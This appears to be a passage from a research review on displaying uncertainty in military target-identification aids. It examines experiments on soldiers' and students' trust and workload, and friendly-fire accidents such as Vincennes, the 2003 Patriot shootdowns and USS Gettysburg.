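The effort needed to read uncertainty on a shared map depends on where it is displayed. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control* (2025) reports a test of two ways to show how certain a target-recognition aid was about each identity. One printed the probabilities in labels on the map, and the other used dots that users had to hover over to read the details. The researchers fed a simulated battle into the Tactical Awareness Kit, a military mapping tool, and paused the simulation at decision points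 to measure how well users understood the situation.

Labels gave the best understanding. Users could see all the probabilities, whereas someone who hovers must first decide which dots to check. The sample was small, and the pauses gave users time that they would not have in a live operation. A map with 50 labels could also become too crowded to use. The result modestly supports displaying probabilities without requiring users to hover when there are few objects.

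### A threat estimate above a walking figure

The most direct test of an uncertainty display on soldiers was a 2024 experiment by Gardony and colleagues, which used the virtual-reality checkpoint and uncertainty displays described earlier. It compared the fluctuating bar and the row of dots with a plain box. The display ranged from "100% friendly" to "100% enemy". The researchers expected both the bar and the dots to reduce errors, and the dots to work best.

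Thirty-six active-duty soldiers took part. The researchers excluded four because of discomfort, very poor performance or incomplete data. They then removed 16 blocks of trials in which eye tracking suggested the soldiers were drowsy, which eliminated three more people. Some of the remaining 29 lacked usable data for at least one display.

Each figure started 50 or 75 metres away. It wore a clear friendly or enemy camouflage pattern, or a mix of the two in which one made up 65% or 51%. To encourage quick decisions, the researchers displayed points for good performance and gave each trial a small chance of ending early, for example because the enemy fired. Soldiers took 3.3 seconds on average, compared with 15.7 in the 2022 version.

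The displays did not change the overall error rate. Soldiers misjudged 48% of the figures with the most mixed patterns, 30% of those with 65% patterns and 27% of those with clear ones. They misjudged 40% of the figures that started far away and 30% of those that started near. The 48% is particularly disappointing because it is close to chance, and an outside estimate should have helped most with patterns from which soldiers could learn almost nothing.

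Timing probably explains part of this. The simulated estimate became more accurate as the figure approached, but soldiers decided long before it arrived. At a brisk two metres per second, a figure that started 75 metres away would still be nearly 70 metres away after 3.3 seconds. Soldiers who decided quickly therefore saw the estimate when it was least accurate.

The displays did seem to change the kind of error that soldiers made with clearly dressed figures. Gardony and colleagues sorted errors by the soldier's answer, so the first column of percentages below gives the share of "enemy" answers that were wrong. The last two columns show roughly how many mistakes these rates imply if half of the figures were enemies.

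| Start and display | "Enemy" answers that were wrong | "Friendly" answers that were wrong | Friends called enemies, per 100 figures | Enemies called friends, per 100 figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near, box only | 10% | 34% | 3 | 24 |
| Near, bar | 10% | 27% | 4 | 17 |
| Near, dots | 5% | 28% | 2 | 19 |
| Far, box only | 18% | 38% | 5 | 28 |
| Far, bar | 39% | 39% | 20 | 20 |
| Far, dots | 33% | 37% | 14 | 21 |

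The last two columns are approximate because they treat the study's statistical estimates as simple proportions. But they imply that soldiers answered "enemy" for about 36% of clearly dressed figures, close to the 34% the researchers report.

For near figures, the bar and dots may have reduced mistakes from about 27 to 21 per 100. For distant figures, soldiers using them missed fewer enemies but mistook three or four times as many friends for enemies, and total mistakes did not fall. At a distance, then, soldiers became more willing to answer "enemy" but no better at telling enemies from friends. This trade-off is harmful if shooting a friend is worse than missing an enemy.

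Gardony and colleagues interpret the change as greater trust in the display when the figure was hard to see. If they are right, the soldiers trusted the estimate more at the distance where it was least reliable. A display could withhold the estimate until it reached a minimum accuracy, or clearly mark it as preliminary, but the experiment tested neither option.

The evidence for this harm is weak. The researchers tested whether errors differed between "enemy" and "friendly" answers within each display, but did not test the increases from 18% to 39% and 33%. The paper gives an interval of 1% to 22% for the 39% estimate, which must be a mistake because the interval excludes the estimate. The interval for the dots, 20% to 47%, looks more reliable, but it overlaps the interval for the box alone, 6% to 34%.

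There were also few relevant answers. Each block had 24 trials (six camouflage patterns at each of four starting points), as in the earlier version, and only four of these trials showed a clearly dressed figure at the far distance. With data from fewer than 30 soldiers, each display had little more than 100 answers to those trials, and fewer than half of the answers were "enemy".

The experiment also can't show whether the displays slowed the soldiers down, which would be a drawback in itself, or sped them up, which could explain some of the extra errors with the bar. The researchers left response times out of the analysis because a coding error delayed the appearance of distant figures by about a second, and the length of the delay varied.

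Gardony and colleagues suggest that soldiers leaned towards "friendly" for clear patterns because their training had taught them to avoid friendly fire. The results for the other patterns fit this explanation poorly. Soldiers answered "enemy" for 55% of the figures with 65% patterns, although training to avoid friendly fire should matter more when the uniform is ambiguous.

### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

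Survey experiments are less realistic than experiments with a rifle or a virtual checkpoint, but they can test many more people. Horowitz and Kahn (2024) gave an aircraft-identification task to 9,000 adults in nine countries. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated it with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 of the original respondents aged 25 or under who had attended university.

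People learned to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten aircraft in seven or ten seconds each. In the harder rounds, one of the three features was completely hidden. In most rounds, people then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

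The advice also came with a level of "confidence", which described the adviser's prior testing. High-confidence advisers had "undergone extensive testing and training", while low-confidence ones were still being tested. Both groups saw the same kind of description for many aircraft, so it was closer to a statement of overall reliability than a probability for a particular aircraft.

Kahn and colleagues report that cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of the easier trials and civilians in 9.0%. The two groups rejected correct advice at almost the same rate, 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for civilians. The researchers conclude that cadets were less prone to automation bias than civilians but no less averse to algorithms, and that both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they followed wrong advice.

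The last conclusion is doubtful. According to the paper, the analysis covers advice that contradicted a person's first answer. But its totals of 516 and 1,592 trials match the number of all easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the person already agreed. Since the advice was right about half the time, a figure of 45% would mean almost everyone who received correct advice rejected it. The 45% probably includes many people who were right from the start and kept their answer.

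In another analysis, limited to trials with wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, AI background, views of AI and accuracy in practice, the predicted rate of following that advice was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians. These rates still include people whose first answer was already wrong. If first answers were as accurate as in practice, cadets abandoned a right answer in about 10% of the cases where the AI contradicted it, and civilians in about 35%. The meal planners described earlier did so in 46%.

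Skill may help explain the gap. Cadets got 77% right in practice, while civilians got 52%, hardly better than guessing. A person who is guessing loses little by accepting someone else's answer. The gap remained statistically significant after adjustment for practice scores, so skill may not explain all of it. The groups also differed in nationality and sex ratio, and the civilians took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge they cannot prove that military training caused the difference.

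The cadets also paid more attention than the civilians to how well tested the source of advice was said to be. They changed 8.5% of their answers after advice from a well-tested source and 4.6% after advice from one still in testing, compared with 11.7% and 11.4% for civilians. These figures come from the paper's text, which gives overall rates of 6.5% for cadets and 11.6% for civilians. Its summary tables give 14% and 23%, with no explanation for the difference, but in both versions cadets changed their answers a little more than half as often as civilians. The description of testing did have a significant effect in the full sample of 9,000, so other age groups may pay more attention to it than these civilians did.

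Kahn and colleagues treat the cadets' response as a sign of good calibration. That response would be sensible if extensive testing made advice more accurate, but in this experiment the researchers randomized the accuracy of the advice. A well-tested adviser was wrong as often as a less tested one, so deferring to it brought no benefit. In the field, a description of testing should include the test conditions, since results from clear weather may not hold in cloud.

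### What soldiers' results add to students'

Even experienced operators may not notice how reliable an aid is. In *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Wilson, Long and colleagues tested 22 US Army drone operators with an average of about six years' experience. The operators spent an hour searching for a high-value target in the Army's simulator while an aid alerted them to possible armoured vehicles. They had to verify each alert and report whether the vehicle was there. The aid was 90% accurate for half of the operators and 70% accurate for the rest.

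Scores on two standard trust questionnaires did not differ measurably between the groups, although one group's aid gave three times as many false alerts. On individual questions, operators with the better aid rated it as more consistent and were more inclined to believe it when they were unsure. Wilson and colleagues had planned to test 34 people but had only 11 in each group, so they were likely to detect only a very large difference. Even so, together with the Canadian finding that people estimate reliability poorly, the result supports telling trained operators the aid's reliability figure instead of expecting them to discover it.

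Skill is probably the most important difference between soldiers and students. Suppose that an aid marks some labels as only 60% likely to be right, and that the operator checks them without regard to the aid's answer. Each check would add 0.17 correct decisions on average at the cadets' practice accuracy of 77%, but subtract 0.08 at the civilians' 52%. Experiments on people who can barely do the task will therefore tend to underestimate how much a confidence display can help a trained operator with a good view.

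Training seems less likely to protect operators from a general shift towards one answer. The reservists reported more hostile contacts when they expected a threat, and the soldiers at the virtual checkpoint apparently answered "enemy" more readily when they saw a bar or dots. Confidence labels had a similar effect on the students using vehicle-selection aids. That such different groups responded similarly is a reason to take the student results seriously, even though the experiments with soldiers were small.

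None of these experiments exposed anyone to danger, and even Kogler's live-fire test used targets that could not shoot back. The Canadian programme had planned a field evaluation but cancelled it because the researchers could not find an exercise that would allow a controlled comparison. Organisers run exercises for training and are reluctant to change them for research. Bryant looked into collecting data at Bold Quest Plus, a combat-identification exercise in Florida in 2008, but it offered no direct way to measure the relevant decisions. The forward air controllers, who make some of the key identification decisions, were helping to run the exercise and so produced no data.

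## Evidence on workload and time pressure

The reviews broadly agree that people who see more of an aid's reasoning or confidence do not usually report a higher workload. However, many of the studies were small, and experimenters often allowed more time than a soldier or an air-defence crew would have, which makes the finding less reassuring.

### What the reviews found

Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir's systematic review, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, screened 1,575 papers and kept 17 experimental studies, about half of them military. Each study compared displays that revealed different amounts about how an automated system worked. Two found higher workload with the fuller display. Of the others that measured workload, four found a reduction and the rest found no change.

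In six of the studies, people judged an aid's proposals, which is the closest match to an operator's task. None of these found a change in workload. People took longer to respond with the fuller display in one study, less time in two and about the same in another.

One of the two increases came from eye tracking. Participants watched a robot that accompanied a squad of soldiers, and their eyes rested longer on the display when it added symbols for the robot's motives, predicted outcomes and uncertainty. In the other study, people supervised a robot in a maze, and their scores on the NASA Task Load Index rose when the robot explained itself in more detail. Most of the rise was in physical demand, which the researchers attributed to extra reading. Reading takes little physical effort, so a chance result on one of the index's six scales seems about as likely.

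Eye measures also disagree. A second study that timed how long people looked at the display found no difference. In a 2020 review of five studies, Bhaskara and colleagues pointed to a possible increase in workload in one that measured pupil size. Longer looks matter in combat even if they take no noticeable effort, because an operator who is reading the display is not searching the scene.

Operators' performance can also fall without a rise in their workload ratings. In one experiment with licensed nuclear plant operators, Skraaning and Jamieson added separate screens that showed what an automated system was doing across the whole plant. The operators rated their workload no higher, but they detected fewer deviations and did fewer checks. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the operators could not watch both the plant and the automation, and that the extra screens drew their attention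 away from the plant.

Meta-analyses have produced different findings on the benefits of transparency. Later researchers cite *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* (Sargent, Walters and Wickens, 2023) as evidence that transparency can improve how people use an aid without taking more time or increasing perceived workload. But in a University of Toronto analysis from the same year, Rajabiyazdi pooled ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. If the benefit is that uncertain, even a small increase in time or workload matters.

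In 2025, Tatasciore and colleagues combined six of their group's vehicle-selection experiments, which gives the clearest pooled result on workload. On average, showing the aid's reasoning lowered perceived workload and made correct decisions faster. People also accepted more of the correct advice, but they did not reject more of the wrong advice, and they became more inclined to agree with the aid. Because the six experiments used nearly the same task, they are good evidence about one well-designed display but weaker evidence about displays in general.

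These reviews mainly cover displays of an aid's reasoning. There is much less evidence on showing uncertainty alone. In the 200-mission experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues (2024), however, confidence labels did not change average workload.

### What a small study can miss

Suppose that people rate their workload from 0 to 100 with a plain display and again with a fuller one, and that the difference between a person's two ratings has a standard deviation of 15 points. Even if the average difference is exactly zero, the true effect could be a rise of this size:

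| People in the study | Largest rise still consistent with the result (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 11 points |
| 20 | 7 points |
| 73 | 3.5 points |
| 176 | 2 points |

The studies in van de Merwe and colleagues' review had samples of 10 to 176 people. A study of 20 people would probably miss a 4.6-point rise in workload, which is the size of the drop that the fuller display produced in Gegoff and colleagues' 2023 experiment.

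Counting significant results across small studies can hide a rise in workload. Three studies of 20 people might each find a rise of five points, with a confidence interval from −2 to 12. A reviewer who counted results would record "no difference" three times, but pooling the studies would show a significant rise, with an interval of about 1 to 9 points. Van de Merwe and colleagues could not pool their 17 studies, partly because some reported very few statistics. To show that a display does not meaningfully raise workload, researchers need to decide beforehand how large a rise would matter and then test enough people to rule it out.

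An average can also hide harm to some operators. For example, a display that helps half of a crew and distracts the other half could show no average effect. *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025) reports that people's ability to use the information a display provides may depend on how well they control their attention.

### Is text the problem?

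One explanation for the mixed results is that text adds to workload, while graphics built into the existing display do not. The studies in the review support this only in part:

| What the fuller display added | Result |
|---|---|
| More explanation from a robot in a maze | Higher rated workload |
| Symbols for a squad robot's motives, predictions and uncertainty | Longer looks at the display |
| Text boxes, bullet points and graphics about vehicle plans | No change in ratings or eye measures |
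| Indicators beside nuclear plant components, with verbal and visual messages | Lower rated workload |
| Separate screens about plant-wide automation | No change in ratings, but fewer deviations detected |

Whether a display uses text or graphics doesn't explain much about its effect on workload. Text raised workload in the maze but not in the vehicle task. Symbols made people look longer at the squad robot's display, and fighter pilots in the earlier combat-classification experiment reported slightly more workload when the display added graphs.

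The work a display saves the operator seems to matter more. In the vehicle-selection experiments, the display spared operators mental arithmetic. The nuclear indicators showed operators what the automation was doing, which they would otherwise have had to work out. The squad robot's symbols gave people more to interpret and saved them little work, because they were only monitoring.

Where the information appears probably matters too. The nuclear operators did better when it was beside the components than when it was on separate screens. However, Skraaning and Jamieson used a different kind of automation in the experiment with separate screens, so it is unclear from this comparison how much of the difference was due to location.

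### What happens when time runs short

Tatasciore and Loft ran the most direct test in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* (2024). People chose vehicles with an aid's help, with either 25 or 12 seconds for each mission. With 12 seconds, they used the aid less accurately and caught fewer of its errors. According to a later summary by Tatasciore and colleagues, showing more of the aid's reasoning did not make up for the lost time.

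A 12-second limit is short for this task, since students in the 200-mission experiment took about 11 seconds on average to make a correct decision, but it is long by combat standards. *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan, 2025) reports similar times for a simulated radar task. In preliminary trials, people took 9 to 15 seconds to classify one object by following a set of rules.

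| Task | Time per decision |
|---|---|
| Vehicle selection, Gegoff and colleagues (2023) | Up to 60 s |
| Vehicle selection, Tatasciore and Loft | Up to 25 s or 12 s |
| Simulated radar, Kaza and colleagues | 9–15 s taken |
| Patriot veto | About 15 s, possibly with several tracks on the screen |
| Pop-up targets on Kogler's range | Visible for 3–4 s |
| Virtual checkpoint, Gardony and colleagues (2024) | 3.3 s taken on average |

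The vehicle experiments therefore apply somewhat to air defence but very little to close combat. Their fuller displays saved people between 1 and 4.5 seconds, mostly by doing arithmetic for them. A soldier who decides in three seconds is not doing arithmetic, so a similar display would save almost no time and would still take time to read. *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, a driving study, cites earlier work to make a similar point, that too much transparency can harm performance in time-sensitive tasks because people need time to process it.

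### Replacing elements and marking fewer of them

If reading takes time, the simplest way to keep workload constant is to change something the operator already looks at. The results for Finger and Bisantz's degraded icons and the Canadian rifle-aid displays both support this. But the changed element may lose some of its original information. For example, an operator may not be able to tell whether a faint symbol means a doubtful identity or a weak sensor signal.

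Designers can also mark doubt only where it could change the decision. If the rules of engagement require 90% confidence, for example, 85% is certainly worth marking, but the difference between 97% and 99% may not be. Reading three marks takes less than a second, compared with the five seconds estimated earlier for reading 20 percentages.

Some indirect evidence supports being selective. In a 2022 study by Frame and colleagues, people looked for the essential elements in military intelligence scenes. One aid highlighted every person and vehicle. Another highlighted fewer things, choosing only the most relevant items, including less obvious ones such as weapons and gas canisters. People identified the essential elements better with the selective aid.

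That study tested highlighting relevant objects, not doubtful labels. The value of a selective display depends on the rule that chooses what to mark. If light cloud makes an aid overconfident, its wrong labels will stay above the 90% threshold and go unmarked. The threshold also has to change when the rules of engagement change, or the display will leave out doubts that now matter.

### Information on request

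Letting operators call up details on demand keeps the screen clear, but it has not improved decisions. It also raised workload in the first *Adaptable Automation Transparency* experiment. In the second, 88 students had up to 30 seconds per mission and could reveal the aid's reasoning at any time with one click. They did so on 43% of missions, but 21 students never did and 12 did every time.

In the second experiment, having the choice did not significantly change workload. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that the difference from the first experiment may come from measurement, because students now rated their workload after every mission instead of once per block. Making the request was also simpler, which may have helped. The students trusted the aid more than they did with the plain display, but they were no better at telling good advice from bad.

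An earlier vehicle study found slightly better results for providing information on request. People who could request information did so on 68% of trials, and they decided faster than people who had to step through all of it in a fixed order, with similar accuracy. Being able to skip details is clearly better than having to page through them, but this doesn't show that a request button is better than a good display that is always visible.

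The main risk is that an aid's most dangerous errors may occur in cases that look easy, where students were less likely to ask. Asking also requires a hand movement, and a soldier with three seconds to decide has no time to make it.

### Adapting to gaze

A display could instead monitor the operator and add information only when it is likely to help. *Eyes on the Mission* (Jei, Demir and Sasangohar, 2026) describes such a system, built for a simulated command centre. Twenty-five students, most with military training or affiliations, protected a convoy using three drones. The system displayed a message, changed a colour or flashed a box only if a student had not looked at an important change within three seconds.

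Students scored significantly higher with the cues on a measure that combined the convoy's condition, mission time and late strikes. But the gain appeared only among those who did the mission without cues first, while the others scored about the same both times. Jei and colleagues think the cues may work best for people who already know the task.

A simpler explanation is that practice and the cues each helped by about the same amount. Practice would then add to the cues' benefit when people used them second and cancel it when they used them first. If so, the average gain across both orders is a fair estimate of the cues' benefit, although a study of 25 people cannot rule out the other explanation.

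The cues did not significantly speed up the first decision after an interruption. Most of the students (88%) said they had not noticed the cues, which is encouraging for workload but makes it harder to be sure how the cues helped. The cues also signalled definite events, such as the loss of a drone, so the experiment does not show that cues about uncertainty would work as well.

Gaze is also an imperfect trigger because people can look straight at something without taking it in, and the system would then withhold a cue they needed. The researchers could not calibrate the eye tracker for two students and had to discard their cued sessions, even though the study took place in a laboratory where nobody wore a helmet or rode in a moving vehicle.

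### Adapting to workload

Other systems adapt to the operator's overall workload. In *Teaming With Technology*, a meta-analysis of studies in industrial settings, Johnson (2025) found that such automation reliably reduces workload and moderately improves performance. Most of that benefit presumably comes from handing tasks to the machine, so it may not extend to a display that only hides information.

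Hallenberg and Palmgren (2025) tested a display closer to a military one in *Visualizing AI-Supported Adaptivity in Command and Control Interfaces*, a master's thesis written with the Swedish defence company Saab. They compared a radar operator's screen with and without an adaptive filter. Under high workload, participants performed better and felt more in control with the filter. Under low workload, they performed similarly either way but felt more in control without it. This supports filtering only when the operator is busy. However, Hallenberg and Palmgren imitated the AI's choices by hand, so the study does not show how operators would cope with a filter that hid the wrong object.

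The system also needs a way to estimate workload. Sensors on the body can do this well in a laboratory but are awkward on duty. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) proposes using data that a submarine already records. More than 15 tracked contacts, or three or more manoeuvres in an hour, would count as high workload, and the system would then hold back low-value cybersecurity alerts. Nobody has yet shown that these signs predict how well a crew reviews alerts, which the paper presents as a hypothesis to test.

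An enemy could exploit such a rule by using a few decoys to push the number of contacts above 15, causing the system to hide alerts just before an attack. The proposal leaves out how fast the display changes, partly because an enemy might influence it, but an enemy can influence the number of contacts too.

### Referring cases according to workload

The most drastic way to protect an operator's time is to show them fewer cases and let the aid decide the rest. Kaza and colleagues worked out which cases to refer. For each one, they calculate:

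referral index = expected cost if the aid decides − expected cost if the person decides at the current workload

The system refers the cases with the highest index to a person. The person's expected loss depends on workload, and the researchers measured this effect by giving people 6, 9, 12 or 15 objects to classify in two minutes. The results were close to those of a simple model in which people classify about ten objects with their usual accuracy and guess the rest as if tossing a coin.

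The table applies this model to the experiment's penalties of 12 points for missing a hostile object and 8 for a false alarm. A person who follows the rules detects 87% of hostile objects and wrongly flags 4.6% of harmless ones.

| Aid's probability that the object is hostile | Cost if the aid decides | Cost if a person with ten objects decides | Cost if a person with 15 objects decides |
|---|---|---|---|
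| 2% | 0.24 | 0.39 | 1.61 |
| 10% | 1.20 | 0.49 | 1.72 |
| 50% | 4.00 | 0.96 | 2.31 |
| 95% | 0.40 | 1.50 | 2.97 |

The person should get the 10% and 50% cases when there are ten objects to classify, but only the 50% case when there are 15, because the person would then make more serious errors than the aid on the others.

A second experiment compared this method with one that always referred seven objects out of 30, regardless of the aid's probabilities. Errors carried a significantly lower penalty when the system chose which cases to refer. The result is less certain than the reported statistics suggest, because the 14 people analysed apparently all worked on the same 12 batches of objects. The aid therefore made the same decisions for everyone, and different batches might have produced a larger or smaller gain.

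Kaza and colleagues also discarded data from anyone who completed less than 55% of the tasks. This removed ten of the 28 people in the first experiment, and those ten may have been the most overloaded. A system tuned to the remaining 18 could refer too many cases to a slower operator.

The larger problem is that the aid decided more than 20 of the 30 objects in a typical round without human review. That may be acceptable for choosing which tracks to watch, but it is much harder to accept for choosing what to shoot. The method also relies on the aid's probabilities, so an overconfident aid would decide the cases that most need human review instead of passing them to a person.

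### When silence looks like certainty

Any method that hides uncertainty makes a label without a warning ambiguous. The label could mean that the aid is confident, that its uncertainty would not change the decision, or that the system has hidden the uncertainty because the operator is busy. Most operators would probably assume that the aid is confident. Conklin and colleagues acknowledge the related risk that handling more alerts automatically under high workload may train operators to approve whatever the system does.

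One remedy is a permanent indicator of what the filter is hiding, such as "9 doubtful labels hidden". Operators can read it in one glance, however many labels are on the screen, and know from it that an unmarked label may still be doubtful. Designers would still need to test whether busy operators notice it. They could also exempt from the filter any object the operator has selected for engagement, so that doubts about its label always appear.

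Conklin and colleagues add two safeguards. The system records everything it hides, which helps investigators afterwards but not the operator at the time. It also regularly makes the operator review a sample of the hidden cases.

A small sample of hidden cases is likely to reveal errors when they are common, but not when they are rare. Suppose the operator reviews five hidden cases and recognises any error in them. If 5% of the hidden cases are wrong, the operator has a 23% chance of finding at least one error. If a change in the weather raises the error rate to 40%, the chance is 92%. The reviews take time, however, and if the system postponed them whenever the operator was busy, they would stop when it was hiding the most cases.

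## Accidents, current operations and rules for fielded systems

Accidents can combine time pressure, faulty equipment and real danger, which few experiments do. After some accidents, investigators published enough detail to compare what the sensors recorded with what the crew believed. In the air-defence cases below, a misleading or missing identification signal played a large part, and the crew could not easily see where the signal had come from or whether the equipment behind it was working.

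### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's air force also used. About seven minutes later two of the ship's missiles hit the airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system, which links its radar, computers and weapons, recorded the whole flight. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compares those recordings with the crew's testimony.

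| Time (GMT) | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported or did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47–06:48 | Climbing from 900 to 2,500 feet, with a transponder code of a type that civil aircraft use | An operator labels the track "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 6,160 feet at 34 nautical miles | An operator reports a military code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters, and another tags the track "F-14" on a large shared screen |
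| 06:51 | 7,000 feet at 29 miles | The ship plans to fire at 20 miles; one officer calls out that it may be a commercial aircraft |
| 06:52 | About 10,000 feet at 20 miles | The captain holds fire while the crew repeats its radio warnings |
| 06:53 | 11,230 feet at 16 miles, 371 knots | The captain hears reports that the aircraft is descending and speeding up |
| 06:54 | 12,370 feet at 12 miles, 380 knots, still climbing | The captain turns the firing key |

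The inquiry does not support the claim in some papers that Aegis "correctly identified" the airliner. Aegis had the right altitude, speed and transponder code, but it could not recognise types of aircraft. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the inquiry that identification was still a matter for human judgment. The radar operators could not tell how large a contact was. People had entered the labels "assumed enemy" and "F-14".

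The accident is therefore a poor example of automation bias. The crew went wrong by believing each other over the system's data. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, concluded that the captain might not have fired if that data had been his only source.

The "F-14" label probably resulted from the way the equipment read transponder codes. An operator read the codes from a separate unit, which accepted replies only from a chosen range, and that range did not move with the selected aircraft. The operator selected Flight 655 as it left the runway and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds, while the unit continued to accept replies from near the airfield. By the time the operator reported the code, the airliner was about 13 miles from the runway. Atmospheric conditions that day could carry signals unusually far, so a military aircraft on the ground may have sent the reply.

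Under the odds formula, such a reply should have barely changed the odds that the approaching aircraft was a fighter. The unit was listening to an airfield that had military aircraft on it, so a military code was about as likely to appear whether the approaching aircraft was a fighter or an airliner. But the tag on the large screen showed only the conclusion. A tag that read "F-14? One reply at 06:50, not matched to this track" would have shown how weak the evidence was. The ship's computers could have supplied the second half of that message, because they stored only the codes they could match to a track and never stored a military code for Flight 655.

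The reports of a descent had a different cause. The large screens could not show current altitude, so the captain depended on what people told him. His air-warfare officer passed on the reports of an operator who was shouting by the end. The officer's console showed the altitude rising, but he did not check it. He later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". Navy medical experts suggested that the operator was convinced an F-14 was attacking and had unconsciously distorted the data to fit that belief. Fogarty also thought the operator might have read out the range as the altitude.

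A reused track number may have added to the confusion. Aegis first numbered the airliner 4474, then switched to 4131, the number another US ship was using for it. About three minutes later, a British ship gave 4474 to a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away. One operator on the Vincennes called up 4474 for five seconds while that aircraft was flying at 448 knots. The ship's report after the shooting gave the airliner's speed as 445 knots, although the airliner never exceeded about 385. The inquiry ruled out a mix-up because no two aircraft had shared the number 4131. But somebody could still have called up the old number and mistaken the strike aircraft's data for the airliner's.

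### Would a better display have saved Flight 655?

The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much these errors mattered. Crowe thought that without the "F-14" label the crew would still have assumed the aircraft was an enemy and would probably have fired anyway. If so, showing the weakness of the evidence for "F-14" would not have been enough to prevent the shooting. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. In that case, an arrow on the large screen showing that the aircraft was climbing might have prevented the shooting.

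Fogarty recommended an option to show altitude on the large screen and a way to make the transponder unit follow the selected track. Crowe added that the screen might say "ascending" or "descending", and that it should separate vital information from the rest. In the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci said the Navy would modify its displays of approaching targets. None of these changes required the system to calculate a probability. (The Navy's later TADMUS programme went further and displayed the evidence for and against each identity.)

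The captain had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire, and he spent much of it on the gunboats. By Crowe's account, the first report of a descent came only 20 to 30 seconds before the decision, which is enough time to glance at an arrow but hardly enough to read a list of reasons. The recordings also contain a rare objective sign of workload, in that one operator pressed the same request button more than 20 times because the officer who had to authorise the request kept pressing keys in the wrong order.

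Help might have been more useful earlier, when the crew checked the flight schedule. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, a sailor looked for a matching flight and found none, partly because the room was dark, the two airports were in different time zones and the flight was late. The airliner had left 27 minutes behind schedule. Software could have done this check and displayed "Iran Air 655 to Dubai, due 06:20, not yet seen". That message would have given the officer who suggested a commercial aircraft some evidence, though not proof, that the track was the airliner.

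### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March 2003, a battery destroyed a British Tornado returning to Kuwait and killed both crew. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that the Patriot system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and had shown it heading for the battery. The Patriot crew sent an electronic identification query to the aircraft and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire. On 2 April, another battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot.

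This time the software did supply the wrong identity. The board criticised the software's rules for recognising anti-radiation missiles as too broad, because they covered weapons from around the world and not just those Iraq might use. It also thought the Tornado's transponder had probably lost power. The crew saw the name of a missile and no friendly reply, and both were weaker evidence than they looked.

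The display could have shown "fits a general missile profile" instead, but that probably would not have stopped the launch, because the crew believed the missile was coming for them and a mistaken delay could have killed them. Knowing how often the label had been wrong might have helped them more. In 2005 a US Defense Science Board task force noted that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, so even very rare errors could cause friendly losses. If one sortie in 10,000 produced a false missile label, there would have been about four such labels during the war. With few or no real anti-radiation missiles, most such warnings would have been false. A crew can't work this out in a minute, so somebody has to calculate it beforehand and include it in the training, the firing rules or the label.

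### USS Gettysburg, 2024

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the US cruiser Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Both crew members ejected and survived. A second missile narrowly missed another F/A-18. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* draws on the Navy's investigation, which found that the ship had mistaken the first jet for an anti-ship cruise missile fired by the Houthis, a Yemeni armed group that was attacking the fleet.

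Several sources of information were failing at the same time. The ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which interrogates transponders, had intermittent faults, including out-of-date returns and replies that did not match other tracking data. The datalink that shares the positions of friendly aircraft had dropped out repeatedly. A radar aircraft overhead had problems, and the cruiser had kept its own radar coverage reduced until shortly before the engagement so that a helicopter could land.

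The Washington Times (2025) reports that a new shift, which took over while the jets were returning, did not know about the IFF fault. The jets appeared on the crew's screens as unknown contacts, and the crew then had only minutes to respond. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that "Bittersweet", the Navy's code word for possible friendly fire, came too late.

An invented example shows how much the missing fault warning could matter. Suppose that nine out of ten aircraft approaching the carrier are friendly, and that a working IFF system gets a reply from 95% of friends and from no enemies:

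| State of the IFF system | What the operator sees | Chance that the aircraft is friendly |
|---|---|---|
| Working | No reply | 31% |
| Not working | No reply | 90% |

The screen looks the same in both cases. An operator who knows about the fault should ignore the missing reply, while one who doesn't will treat a probable friend as a probable enemy. Of these accidents, an error-aware display seems most likely to have helped in this one, and it would have needed only a few words beside the label, as in "unknown (IFF fault)".

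The system would first have to detect its own fault, which is difficult when an old return looks like a fresh one. One solution is to keep interrogating something known to be friendly, such as the ship's own helicopter, and, if no reply comes, to mark every "unknown" label as unreliable. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* relays a report that the ship's identification systems broke down an average of 11 times a day. An alarm that sounded each time would soon annoy operators into ignoring it. A change to the label would not interrupt them and would appear only where it affected a decision.

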